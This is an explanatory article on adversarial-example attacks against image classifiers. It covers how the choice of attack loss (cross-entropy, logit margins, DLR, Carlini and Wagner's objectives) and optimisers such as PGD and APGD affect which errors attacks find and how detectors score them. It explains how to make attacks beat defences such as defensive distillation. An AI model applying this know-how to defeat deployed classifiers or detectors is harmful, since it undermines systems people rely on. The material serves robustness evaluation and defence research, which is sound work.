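# Attack losses beyond cross-entropy: how the objective shapes adversarial examples and their detection

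## What does an attack maximise, and what is a detector asked to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have since worked on two kinds of defence. One trains classifiers to resist such changes. The other leaves the classifier as it is and adds a detector, a separate program that flags suspicious inputs.

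Testing either defence requires attacks, and almost every attack searches for an altered input by maximising a function of the classifier's output, called the attack loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which engineers minimise when training most classifiers. Attacks can use other losses, and the choice affects both which errors they find and how a detector responds to the resulting inputs.

### The attacker's goal and its stand-in

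A classifier for K classes turns an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into K raw scores called logits, z_1 to z_K. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. To read the logits as probabilities one applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes the prediction. Suppose a three-class classifier gives an input the logits (5, 2, 1), and the first class is the true one. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 158.5. The probabilities are therefore about (0.936, 0.047, 0.017), so the classifier is both correct and confident.

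The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong. The simplest form of this goal is the zero-one loss, which equals 0 when the predicted class is the true class and 1 otherwise. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack problem as maximising this loss over all allowed changes to the input. Gradient methods cannot do that. Grosse's lecture notes, *Training a Classifier*, explain why for training, and the same reasoning holds for an attacker who varies the input instead of the weights. Away from the boundary between two classes, a small enough change leaves the prediction the same, so the derivative is zero, and on the boundary the loss jumps and has no derivative. If a small change to the image moves the logits from (5, 2, 1) to (4.9, 2.1, 1), the attacker has made progress, but the zero-one loss stays at 0.

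Hence the need for a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the one that matters. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class, which in terms of logits is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

with y the true class. For the example it is about 0.07, and after the small change it is about 0.08, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is simply the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class: here (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). Going uphill therefore means lowering the true-class logit and raising every other logit, each in proportion to the probability it already has. The chain rule carries this derivative back through the network to the pixels.

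The use of cross-entropy in attacks comes from training. As Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so training a classifier to a low enough cross-entropy guarantees a low error rate. (The bound holds exactly with logarithms to base 2, because an error means that the true class has a probability of at most one half, and hence that the cross-entropy is at least 1.) An attacker maximises cross-entropy, but raising an upper bound does not force the zero-one loss to rise. An attack can therefore reach the highest cross-entropy available and still leave the prediction correct, even when another allowed perturbation would cause an error. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise a margin between logits instead.

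### Budgets, norms and one step of PGD

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under L2, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and under L1 it limits the sum of the absolute changes. A common L∞ budget for small colour images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

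Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures, has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L∞ size of 0.031, an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the uphill direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

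x_new = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the result to the allowed region. (The name says descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

If a pixel's original brightness is 120, an L∞ budget of 8 lets it take any value from 112 to 128. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and keeps only the signs. Suppose the step size is 2 and earlier steps have brought this pixel to 127. If the sign for this pixel is positive, the step takes it to 129, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the sign is negative, the pixel moves to 125, which is within the limit. All 3,072 values move in this way at once, and a further clip keeps them between 0 and 255. Under an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length,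 and the projection shrinks the whole change until it fits the budget.

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The cross-entropy values it reached were close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. This is good evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy well on those networks, but it does not show whether maximising some other function would have caused more errors.

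Three years later, Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD could badly overestimate robustness, and named the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) addresses the step size. It starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and adds momentum, so that each move keeps a quarter of the previous one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long time to explore before it makes finer adjustments near the end. The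 user chooses only the number of iterations.

The attack described so far is untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and maximises a loss that favours it. Attackers who would accept any wrong class often still use targeted attacks, trying several targets in turn and keeping any success. This works well but is slow. On one CIFAR-10 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, timed targeted APGD at 1,938 seconds, against 276 for an untargeted version. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack, was 67.29% with the targeted version and 68.23% with the untargeted one.

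### Loss, optimiser and budget are separate choices

The loss is the function the attack maximises, the optimiser (FGSM, PGD, APGD) is the method for maximising it, and the budget limits how large the perturbation can be. Attack names in the literature blur the three. "The PGD attack" usually means PGD with cross-entropy, while "APGD-DLR" names both an optimiser and a loss. But each can be changed without changing the others. Guo and colleagues, for instance, list eight surrogate losses and build their attack on APGD's update rule.

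Croce and Hein measured the separate effects of the optimiser and the loss on 43 networks trained to withstand L∞ attacks. Switching from the most successful variant of PGD to APGD, while keeping cross-entropy, lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss, a rescaled margin between logits, then lowered it to 48.53%. On those networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy several times more than changing the optimiser did. This ratio does not hold in general, because the choice of loss made only a marginal difference on networks trained against L2 attacks.

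A larger budget does not make up for an ill-suited loss either. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), the researchers ran APGD with cross-entropy on a two-class task at an L∞ budget of 255/255. This budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so a misclassified input must exist if the classifier ever predicts the other class. Even after extensive tuning, the attack did not bring one of the models down to 0% robust accuracy, so the search must have failed. The researchers then changed the loss to a plain margin.

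### What a detector does, and how to score it

A detector takes an input, often with the classifier's internal activations, computes a score, and flags the input as attacked if the score passes a threshold. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing detectors, divides them into supervised and unsupervised. A supervised detector trains on both clean and attacked inputs, while an unsupervised detector trains only on clean inputs and flags whatever departs from them. Generating the attacked inputs for supervised training requires choosing a loss, an optimiser and a budget. Granese and colleagues trained all their supervised detectors on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 0.03125, then tested them against many other attacks. An unsupervised detector needs no such choice, but it still relies on attacked inputs differing from clean ones in the quantity it measures.

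Most detection results are reported as AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that the area equals this probability. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. FPR at 95% TPR, for which lower is better, is the share of clean inputs the detector wrongly flags (the false positive rate) when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked inputs (the true positive rate).

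Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four attacked ones score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The attacked input scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one attacked and one clean input, so the AUROC is 0.875. To catch at least 95% of the attacks, the detector must catch all four, which puts the threshold at 0.4. One of the four clean inputs scores above that, so the false positive rate is 25%.

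A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high false positive rate when it must catch 95% of attacks. If 18 of 20 attacked inputs score above all ten clean inputs and the other two score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.90. But catching 95% means catching 19, so the threshold must drop to the score of one of the two low-scoring attacked inputs, and the detector then flags every clean input. If those two came from a different attack loss than the other 18, a single average would hide the detector's complete failure on that loss.

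The meaning of a false positive rate (FPR) also depends on which class counts as positive. In attack detection it is the attacked inputs, but in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, it can be the ordinary ones, as in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). "FPR at 95% TPR" then means the share of unusual inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

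A detector's score depends on the attack as well as the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports the AUROC of one detector on one CIFAR-10 network: 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's bundle of four attacks), 0.888 against Square Attack (a random search that uses no gradients), and 0.880 against FGSM. Differences in the loss cannot explain this spread, because PGD and FGSM have the highest and lowest scores even though both maximise cross-entropy in their standard forms.

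### Two errors that look different

Suppose two attacks succeed on the earlier input with logits (5, 2, 1), one ending at (2, 5, 1) and the other at (2.9, 3.0, 2.8). Both give the second class the highest logit, so both have a zero-one loss of 1 and serve the attacker's stated purpose equally well. At (2, 5, 1), the wrong class has a probability of 0.936, the same as the right class had before the attack. At (2.9, 3.0, 2.8), the probabilities are about (0.33, 0.37, 0.30), so the wrong class is only slightly ahead. A detector that flags unconfident predictions would catch the second attack but miss the first.

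Different losses move points to different places. Granese and colleagues drew 600 points in the plane from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, trained a small classifier to separate them and attacked it with PGD. With cross-entropy as the loss, the attacked points landed in the region of the opposite class. With Gini impurity, a loss that is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly, they gathered where the classifier was least certain. The budgets also differed, 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini impurity, because the researchers set each one to bring the classifier's accuracy down to 50%. The comparison therefore changes two of the three choices at once, the loss and the budget, although a larger budget alone would hardly explain why points stop at the boundary.

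The central practical question is whether a detector that catches an adversarial input made with one loss also catches one made with another, when both inputs fool the classifier. The evidence comes almost entirely from image classification, and much of the evidence on detectors comes from small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Surrogate losses are also needed outside image classification. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) replaces the zero-one loss with a surrogate for networks that label the nodes of a graph. A node can have several labels at once, so surrogates designed for mutually exclusive classes do not apply.

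## Why do margin losses find errors that cross-entropy misses?

Attacks that maximize cross-entropy can fail for two unrelated reasons. First, when a classifier is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can become too small for the computer to represent, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Rescaling the logits fixes this numerical problem. Second, with three or more classes, cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified input than at a misclassified one, so even a perfect search for its maximum may return an image that the classifier gets right. Extra numerical precision does not help here because the loss is misaligned with the attacker's goal. Margin losses, which compare the true class's logit with a rival's, largely avoid both problems but have other weaknesses.

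### How the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. The probabilities come from differentiating the logarithm in the formula, and the −1 comes from differentiating −z_y. Every entry of the gradient therefore approaches zero as the true class's probability approaches 1.

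The scale of the logits affects how close that probability comes to 1, but not which class the classifier predicts. Multiplying every logit by 10, for example, keeps the classes in the same order, so the same perturbations fool the classifier. The table below shows how rescaling changes the gradient for the earlier example, with logits (5, 2, 1) and the first class true. Its last column gives the result in single precision, the 32-bit number format standard in neural-network software.

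| Logits | Exact gradient | Gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.585, 0.307, 0.278) | the same |
| (5, 2, 1) | (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) | the same |
| (50, 20, 10) | (−9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸) | (0, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸) |
| (500, 200, 100) | (−5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹, 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹, 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴) | (0, 0, 0) |

With the logits multiplied by 10, the computer adds 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the sum rounds to 1, the true class gets a probability of exactly 1, and its entry in the gradient becomes 0. The attack still raises the second logit but no longer lowers the first. With the logits multiplied by 100, the exponentials are smaller than the smallest positive single-precision number, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer replaces them with 0 (underflow), and the whole gradient becomes 0.

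PGD ignores the gradient's length, so a small gradient does harm only through the computer's rounding. In exact arithmetic, larger logits would even help the attacker. For logits (50, 20, 10), the exact gradient is almost a multiple of (−1, 1, 0), because the third class has only 1/22,000 of the weight of the second. Following it lowers the true class's logit and raises its nearest rival's, as an attacker would want.

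According to *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023), the cross-entropy gradient underflows to zero once the gap between the two largest logits exceeds about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. PGD then takes steps of length zero, so the measured robust accuracy equals the accuracy on clean images.

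Only a few classifiers have gaps that large. Yu and Xu plotted the gaps for three networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. No gap exceeded 10 for two of the networks, one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and the other with hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and weights. For the third, which Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019 with a method called neural level sets, most gaps exceeded the single-precision threshold, and the plot extended to about 25,000.

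Croce and Hein had already used Atzmon's network to show how the scale of the logits affects an attack. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, at an L∞ budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's decisions, but it was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Such large divisors were useful because the gaps between the logits were so large. Division by 10 reduces a gap of 10,000 to 1,000, which is still far above the single-precision threshold. Division by 100 reduces it to 100, just below the threshold, and division by 1,000 reduces it to 10.

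Croce and Hein attacked the same network on the full test set with seven optimisers (APGD and six variants of PGD). With cross-entropy, all seven gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. This exact agreement is suspicious, because optimisers normally differ a little and can only tie like this when they have no gradient to work with. With a plain margin between logits as the loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy to about 40%.

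Yu and Xu also found that the margin loss's advantage of 39 percentage points over cross-entropy on Atzmon's network was almost entirely an artefact of how the computer evaluated cross-entropy. They kept cross-entropy but, at every step, divided the logits by the current gap, which they treated as a constant when differentiating. This sets the gap to 1, so the leading terms cannot underflow. Robust accuracy was 79.12% under ordinary cross-entropy, 40.07% under the margin loss and 40.06% under rescaled cross-entropy. An evaluator who compares attack losses without checking the gradients for zeros can easily mistake such an artefact for a better loss.

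Targeted attacks with cross-entropy do not start with vanishing gradients. An attacker targeting the second class minimises −log p_2, whose gradient at logits (5, 2, 1) is (0.936, −0.953, 0.017). At (500, 200, 100) it is (1, −1, 0), to within rounding error. The gradient vanishes only once the target has nearly all the probability, and by then the attack has succeeded. Vanishing gradients are therefore mainly a problem for untargeted attacks on inputs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

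### When a correct prediction has the higher loss

Suppose an attacker can produce two altered versions of an image within the budget. For the first, the classifier gives the true class and two other classes probabilities of (0.45, 0.28, 0.27), so it is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.80. For the second, the probabilities are (0.49, 0.51, 0.00), so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first version and concludes that the classifier withstood the attack. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which is lower in the first version. The classifier is still correct there because the remaining probability is split between two classes, whereas in the second version nearly all of it is on one class, which exceeds the true class.

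*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the cross-entropy values of errors and correct predictions overlap. An error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, which is the previous section's bound in natural logarithms. In a correct prediction the true class is the most probable of K classes, so its probability is above 1/K and the cross-entropy is below log K. A value below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, a value above log K guarantees an error, and anything in between could be either. This ambiguous range widens with the number of classes, because log K is 1.10 for 3 classes, 2.30 for 10 and 6.91 for 1,000.

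With two classes, cross-entropy has no ambiguous range, because it equals log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and rises whenever m does. Cross-entropy and the margin loss therefore have the same maxima. This means misalignment cannot explain why cross-entropy failed on the two-class task in the election study, so the cause must be the arithmetic or the search.

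A counterexample by Robey and colleagues shows that cross-entropy can be higher on a correct prediction than on an error, by an arbitrarily large margin. It compares two perturbations of an input to a classifier with K classes. The first gives the true class a probability just over 1/K and spreads the rest evenly among the other classes, so the prediction is still correct. The second gives the true class just under one half and a single rival just over one half, so the prediction is wrong. As K grows, the loss of the correct prediction increases without bound, while that of the error stays near 0.69. With 1,000 classes and a true-class probability of 0.0011, the correct prediction has a loss of 6.8.

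This proves that an attack with cross-entropy can fail even when it finds the true maximum of the loss, but not that it often does. A real network may have no input within the budget that produces such evenly spread probabilities. An attack that checks the prediction after every step and keeps any misclassified input it finds still succeeds if it later moves to a correctly classified input with a higher loss. APGD in its published form is more likely to lose the error, because it keeps and returns the point with the highest loss.

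The best evidence for misalignment in practice comes from networks whose logits are too small to cause underflow. On the hypersphere-embedding network, Yu and Xu measured a robust accuracy of 61.43% with cross-entropy and 55.35% with the margin loss, using the same optimiser and 100 iterations for both. Small logits produce evenly spread probabilities. With the logits (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) in the first row of the table above, the gradient raises the third class almost as strongly as the second, so nearly half of the upward push goes to a class that is less likely to overtake the true one.

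Yu and Xu offer rounding error as a different explanation. In a half-precision calculation with two classes, they found that the relative error in the gradient was smallest when the gap between the top logits was about 1, and grew as the gap shrank towards zero. When they held the gap fixed during an attack on the TRADES network, the attack was also strongest near 1 and weaker at smaller values. But the pattern was much the same when they repeated the attack in half, single and double precision. Double precision reduces rounding errors by a factor of about four trillion compared with half precision, so it should have restored the attack's strength at small gaps if rounding were the cause.

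Misalignment explains the pattern more simply. At logits of (3.0, 2.9, 2.8), cross-entropy splits its upward push between the two wrong classes about 52 to 48. Rescaling the logits so that the top gap is 1 changes the split to 73 to 27, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the higher logit. Rescaling therefore prevents underflow when the logits are too large and reduces misalignment when they are too small. On the hypersphere-embedding network, rescaling lowered robust accuracy to 53.85%, below the margin loss's result.

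### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The margin loss came into common use with Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their setting differs from PGD's. The attacker names a target class t and, instead of staying within a fixed budget, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output t. The attack minimises

(size of the change) + c · f(altered input)

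where f is a function designed to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target class, and the constant c sets how much f counts against the size of the change. Because the attacker minimises f, the signs are the reverse of those for an attack loss that is maximised.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random instances. For each, they searched for a good value of c in 20 steps, running 10,000 iterations of the Adam optimiser at each step. The table gives their MNIST results for the average case over target classes, obtained with a change of variables that keeps pixel values in the valid range. They report that the seven ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

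| Objective | Basis | Success | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | smoothed version of f2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | smoothed version of f6 | 100% | 3.53 |

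The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes f2, f3 and f4 look better than they are, since the instances on which they failed were presumably harder. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives. That is fair for the size of its changes in this column, but it succeeded every time, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half of the instances.

The most informative comparison is between f2 and f6. Both subtract the target's score from the highest other score and stop at zero. The only difference is that f6 uses logits instead of probabilities, which raises the success rate from 44% to 100%. So a margin makes a good objective only if it is between logits, or at least between quantities that do not flatten out as probabilities do. The good result for f5 fits this, because the logarithm undoes most of the effect of the exponential in softmax.

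Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by following a straight line from the original image to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each data set. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep close to the boundary. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. To leave the original image, the attack needs a very large c, the weight on its loss, which averaged 10⁶ for f4. Once the attack is past the flat part of the curve, the same c drives it quickly toward the target without keeping the change small. They apply this argument to cross-entropy as well, but it fits attacks that lower the true class's probability better than attacks that raise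 a target's, where the gradient of cross-entropy is close to 1 from the start.

Later work supports the preference for logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks, and the attack succeeded on every image with its default logit objective. The paper also shows that the attack can stall at a loss of zero if the objective uses softmax outputs or cross-entropy instead.

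This choice also determined whether attacks succeeded against a well-known defence, defensive distillation. In defensive distillation, engineers train a network with its logits divided by a large constant, the temperature, and remove the division before using the network. The finished network has very large logits, much like those in the lower rows of the first table. The defence's developers had tested it with an attack called JSMA, which normally takes its gradients from the logits, but they told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the softmax outputs for the distilled networks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detection, credits the logit-based objective with making Carlini and Wagner's attack effective against distillation.

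### What the margin loss does and does not guarantee

For an untargeted attack that maximises its loss, f6 becomes

margin loss = (highest wrong-class logit) − z_y

and it is positive exactly when the input is misclassified. At logits of (5, 2, 1) it is −3. Its gradient there is (−1, 1, 0), and it stays (−1, 1, 0) at (50, 20, 10) and (500, 200, 100), so confidence does not weaken it. The margin loss also ranks the two images from the earlier example correctly. Taking logarithms of their probabilities as logits gives −0.47 for the correct prediction and 0.04 for the error. Carlini and Wagner's version includes a constant, κ, which stops the attack at a chosen distance beyond the boundary and so controls how confident the resulting error is.

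Robey and colleagues prove that if any perturbation within the budget causes an error, the one that maximizes the margin loss does too. Wherever an error exists, some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, so the margin there is positive and the maximum must also be positive. If the maximum is not positive, no allowed perturbation causes an error. This result holds for any classifier, whereas a similar theorem from 2019 covered only linear functions. Maximizing cross-entropy offers no such guarantee when there are more than two classes.

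The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which gradient methods may fail to do for a neural network. The margin loss is awkward to optimise because it contains a maximum over wrong classes. Robey and colleagues make the search easier by splitting it into K − 1 problems, one for each wrong class j, and maximising the difference z_j − z_y in each. The best result across these problems is the answer to the original one.

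Le and colleagues count the margin loss among the misaligned losses, which appears to contradict this, but they address a different question. Robey and colleagues compare perturbations of one input to one classifier, whereas Le and colleagues compare whole classifiers by their Wasserstein risk, the worst average loss an attacker can cause by shifting the data within an overall limit on movement. In one version, the limit applies to each image separately, as in standard attacks. Other versions let the attacker move some images further by moving others less.

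Their first theorem states that ranking classifiers by this risk always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. The second covers a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. For each of these losses and any positive budget, there is a data set on which a classifier that fails almost everywhere under attack has a lower risk than one that never fails.

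A classifier can have a lower average margin loss than another and still make more errors. For example, suppose classifiers A and B are tested on 100 images, and no allowed perturbation changes their scores. A gets 99 images wrong, each with a margin loss of 0.01, and the last one right with a margin loss of −10. B gets all 100 right, each with a margin loss of −0.01. The average loss is −0.09 for A and −0.01 for B, so A looks better although it is wrong on 99% of the images. The sign of each loss shows whether the image is misclassified, but in the average, A's one large negative loss outweighs its 99 small positive ones.

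Le and colleagues also looked for such reversals among trained networks. They compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and found one that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy. They produced more extreme reversals by selecting single images on which the classifier with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right. Those images show that reversals occur in real networks, but not that they are common. The reversals are a reason to report robust accuracy rather than average loss under attack when comparing defences, but they don't weaken the case for using the margin loss to find errors.

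### The difference of logits ratio

The margin loss grows with the logits: if they double, so does the loss. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could therefore still hide the gradient in principle, and they propose a loss that rescaling leaves unchanged. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong-class logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

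For logits (5, 2, 1), DLR is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −30/40, which is still −0.75, and the same holds for any positive scale. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the value either. Neither change affects the predicted class, so DLR matches the classifier's decisions more closely than cross-entropy or the plain margin does. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for correct predictions and is positive only for errors.

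The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. At (5, 2, 1), the gradient of DLR in the logits is (−0.0625, 0.25, −0.1875). Following it raises the second logit, as with the margin loss, but lowers the third three times as strongly as the true class's logit. Croce and Hein intend something like this, since the ratio is larger at points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. This is a drawback when the second and third logits start nearly equal. At (5, 1.1, 1), the gradient is about (−0.006, 0.25, −0.244), so following it mostly separates two wrong classes and barely lowers the true one. As the second logit approaches the first, the third entry of the gradient shrinks to zero and DLR behaves like the margin loss.

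A targeted version needs a different denominator. Suppose the attacker's target is the class that is currently third. With the original denominator, the loss would be −(z_y − z_t)/(z_y − z_t), which equals −1 whatever the logits are and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit with the average of the third and fourth:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

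If the example had a fourth class with a logit of 0, the denominator would be 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The loss would be −3/4.5, or −0.67, with the second class as the target and −4/4.5, or −0.89, with the third. Both values change as the attack progresses.

DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four. Neither can be used on a two-class task such as the one in the election study, so the plain margin is the natural choice.

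### What margin losses still get wrong

Dependence on scale is the least serious of the margin loss's weaknesses, at least for PGD. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the gradient by the same constant, which PGD removes when it takes signs or rescales the length of the step. The constant does matter in Carlini and Wagner's own attack, where c has to balance the loss against the size of the change. Atzmon's network is a severe test of scale dependence because the gaps between its logits are in the thousands, yet the plain margin did better on it than DLR. In Croce and Hein's best untargeted attacks, the network's accuracy fell to about 40% with the margin and 44% with DLR. Across all their networks, though, the plain margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on some and never more than 5 points better.

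A more fundamental limitation is that the gradient of the margin loss depends on only two logits, and the gradient of DLR on only three. Cross-entropy uses all the logits, and it is the stronger attack on some networks. For a ResNet-50 from a public robustness library, Yu and Xu report a robust accuracy of 51.56% with cross-entropy, 52.07% with the margin loss and 52.81% with DLR. Croce and Hein found the same order on that network with their own optimiser. The differences are small, but they show that margin losses miss some errors that cross-entropy finds.

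Yu and Xu blame the discarded logits. To test this, they scaled up the logits until the probabilities of all but a chosen number of classes underflowed to zero, and then attacked with cross-entropy. On the TRADES network, the attack became stronger as they included more logits. However, they had to change the scale to change the number of logits, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. A scale large enough to eliminate the fourth class usually leaves the third with negligible weight. The improvement could come from a better scale as much as from the additional classes.

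The highest-scoring wrong class can also change during an attack. If the true class is first and the logits are (5, 2, 1.9), the margin loss includes the second logit but not the third. If a step to raise the second logit happens to raise the third more, the next step targets the third class instead, and the attack may alternate between the two without raising either above the true class. Cross-entropy is less prone to this because its gradient raises both at once.

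The attacker does worse when the class that starts closest to the true class is not the one that can overtake it. Suppose that, within the budget, the second class can get no closer than 0.5 below the true class, while the third can end up 0.2 above it. An untargeted attack that starts at (5, 2, 1) raises the second class relative to the true class and may stop at a margin of −0.5. The guarantee that Robey and colleagues proved still holds, since the true maximum is 0.2, but the search has not reached that maximum. A targeted attack on the third class would find the error.

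The main argument for running a margin loss against one target at a time is that it finds more errors. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), Croce and Hein found that targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs, one for each target, while the untargeted attack had five random restarts. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and leaves the other 990 untested.

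## What happens when the attack asks for a confident error?

The zero-one loss gives an attacker full credit as soon as a wrong class has the highest logit, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 100. Some attackers need a bigger lead, because the classifier may reject low-probability predictions or because they want an error that survives changes to the image or transfers to another network. These attackers use a confidence objective, a loss that keeps rewarding a larger lead after the prediction has changed.

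### Three ways to demand confidence

Carlini and Wagner's logit objective demands confidence through the constant κ. For a target class t, the function f that their attack minimises alongside the size of the change is

f = max( highest other logit − z_t , −κ )

The value of f falls until the target leads every other class by κ. After that, f stays at −κ and has no gradient, so only the size term affects the image, moving it back towards the original. In the finished example, the target therefore leads by about κ.

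If the target class's logit exceeds those of the other K − 1 classes by at least κ, its probability is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−κ)). With ten classes, that is 0.23 for κ = 1, 0.94 for κ = 5 and 0.9996 for κ = 10. But κ is a difference between logits, so how hard it is to reach depends on their scale. A margin of 10 is large for a network whose top two logits usually differ by 5, but trivial for one where they differ by thousands.

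The untargeted version is easier to satisfy, because the wrong class only has to lead the true class. Suppose the first class is the true one and the probabilities are (0.01, 0.50, 0.49). The second class leads the true class by 3.9 logits, which satisfies κ = 3, even though the third class is almost as probable as the second.

Targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t, needs no constant. It reaches zero only when the target has all the probability, so more confidence always improves it.

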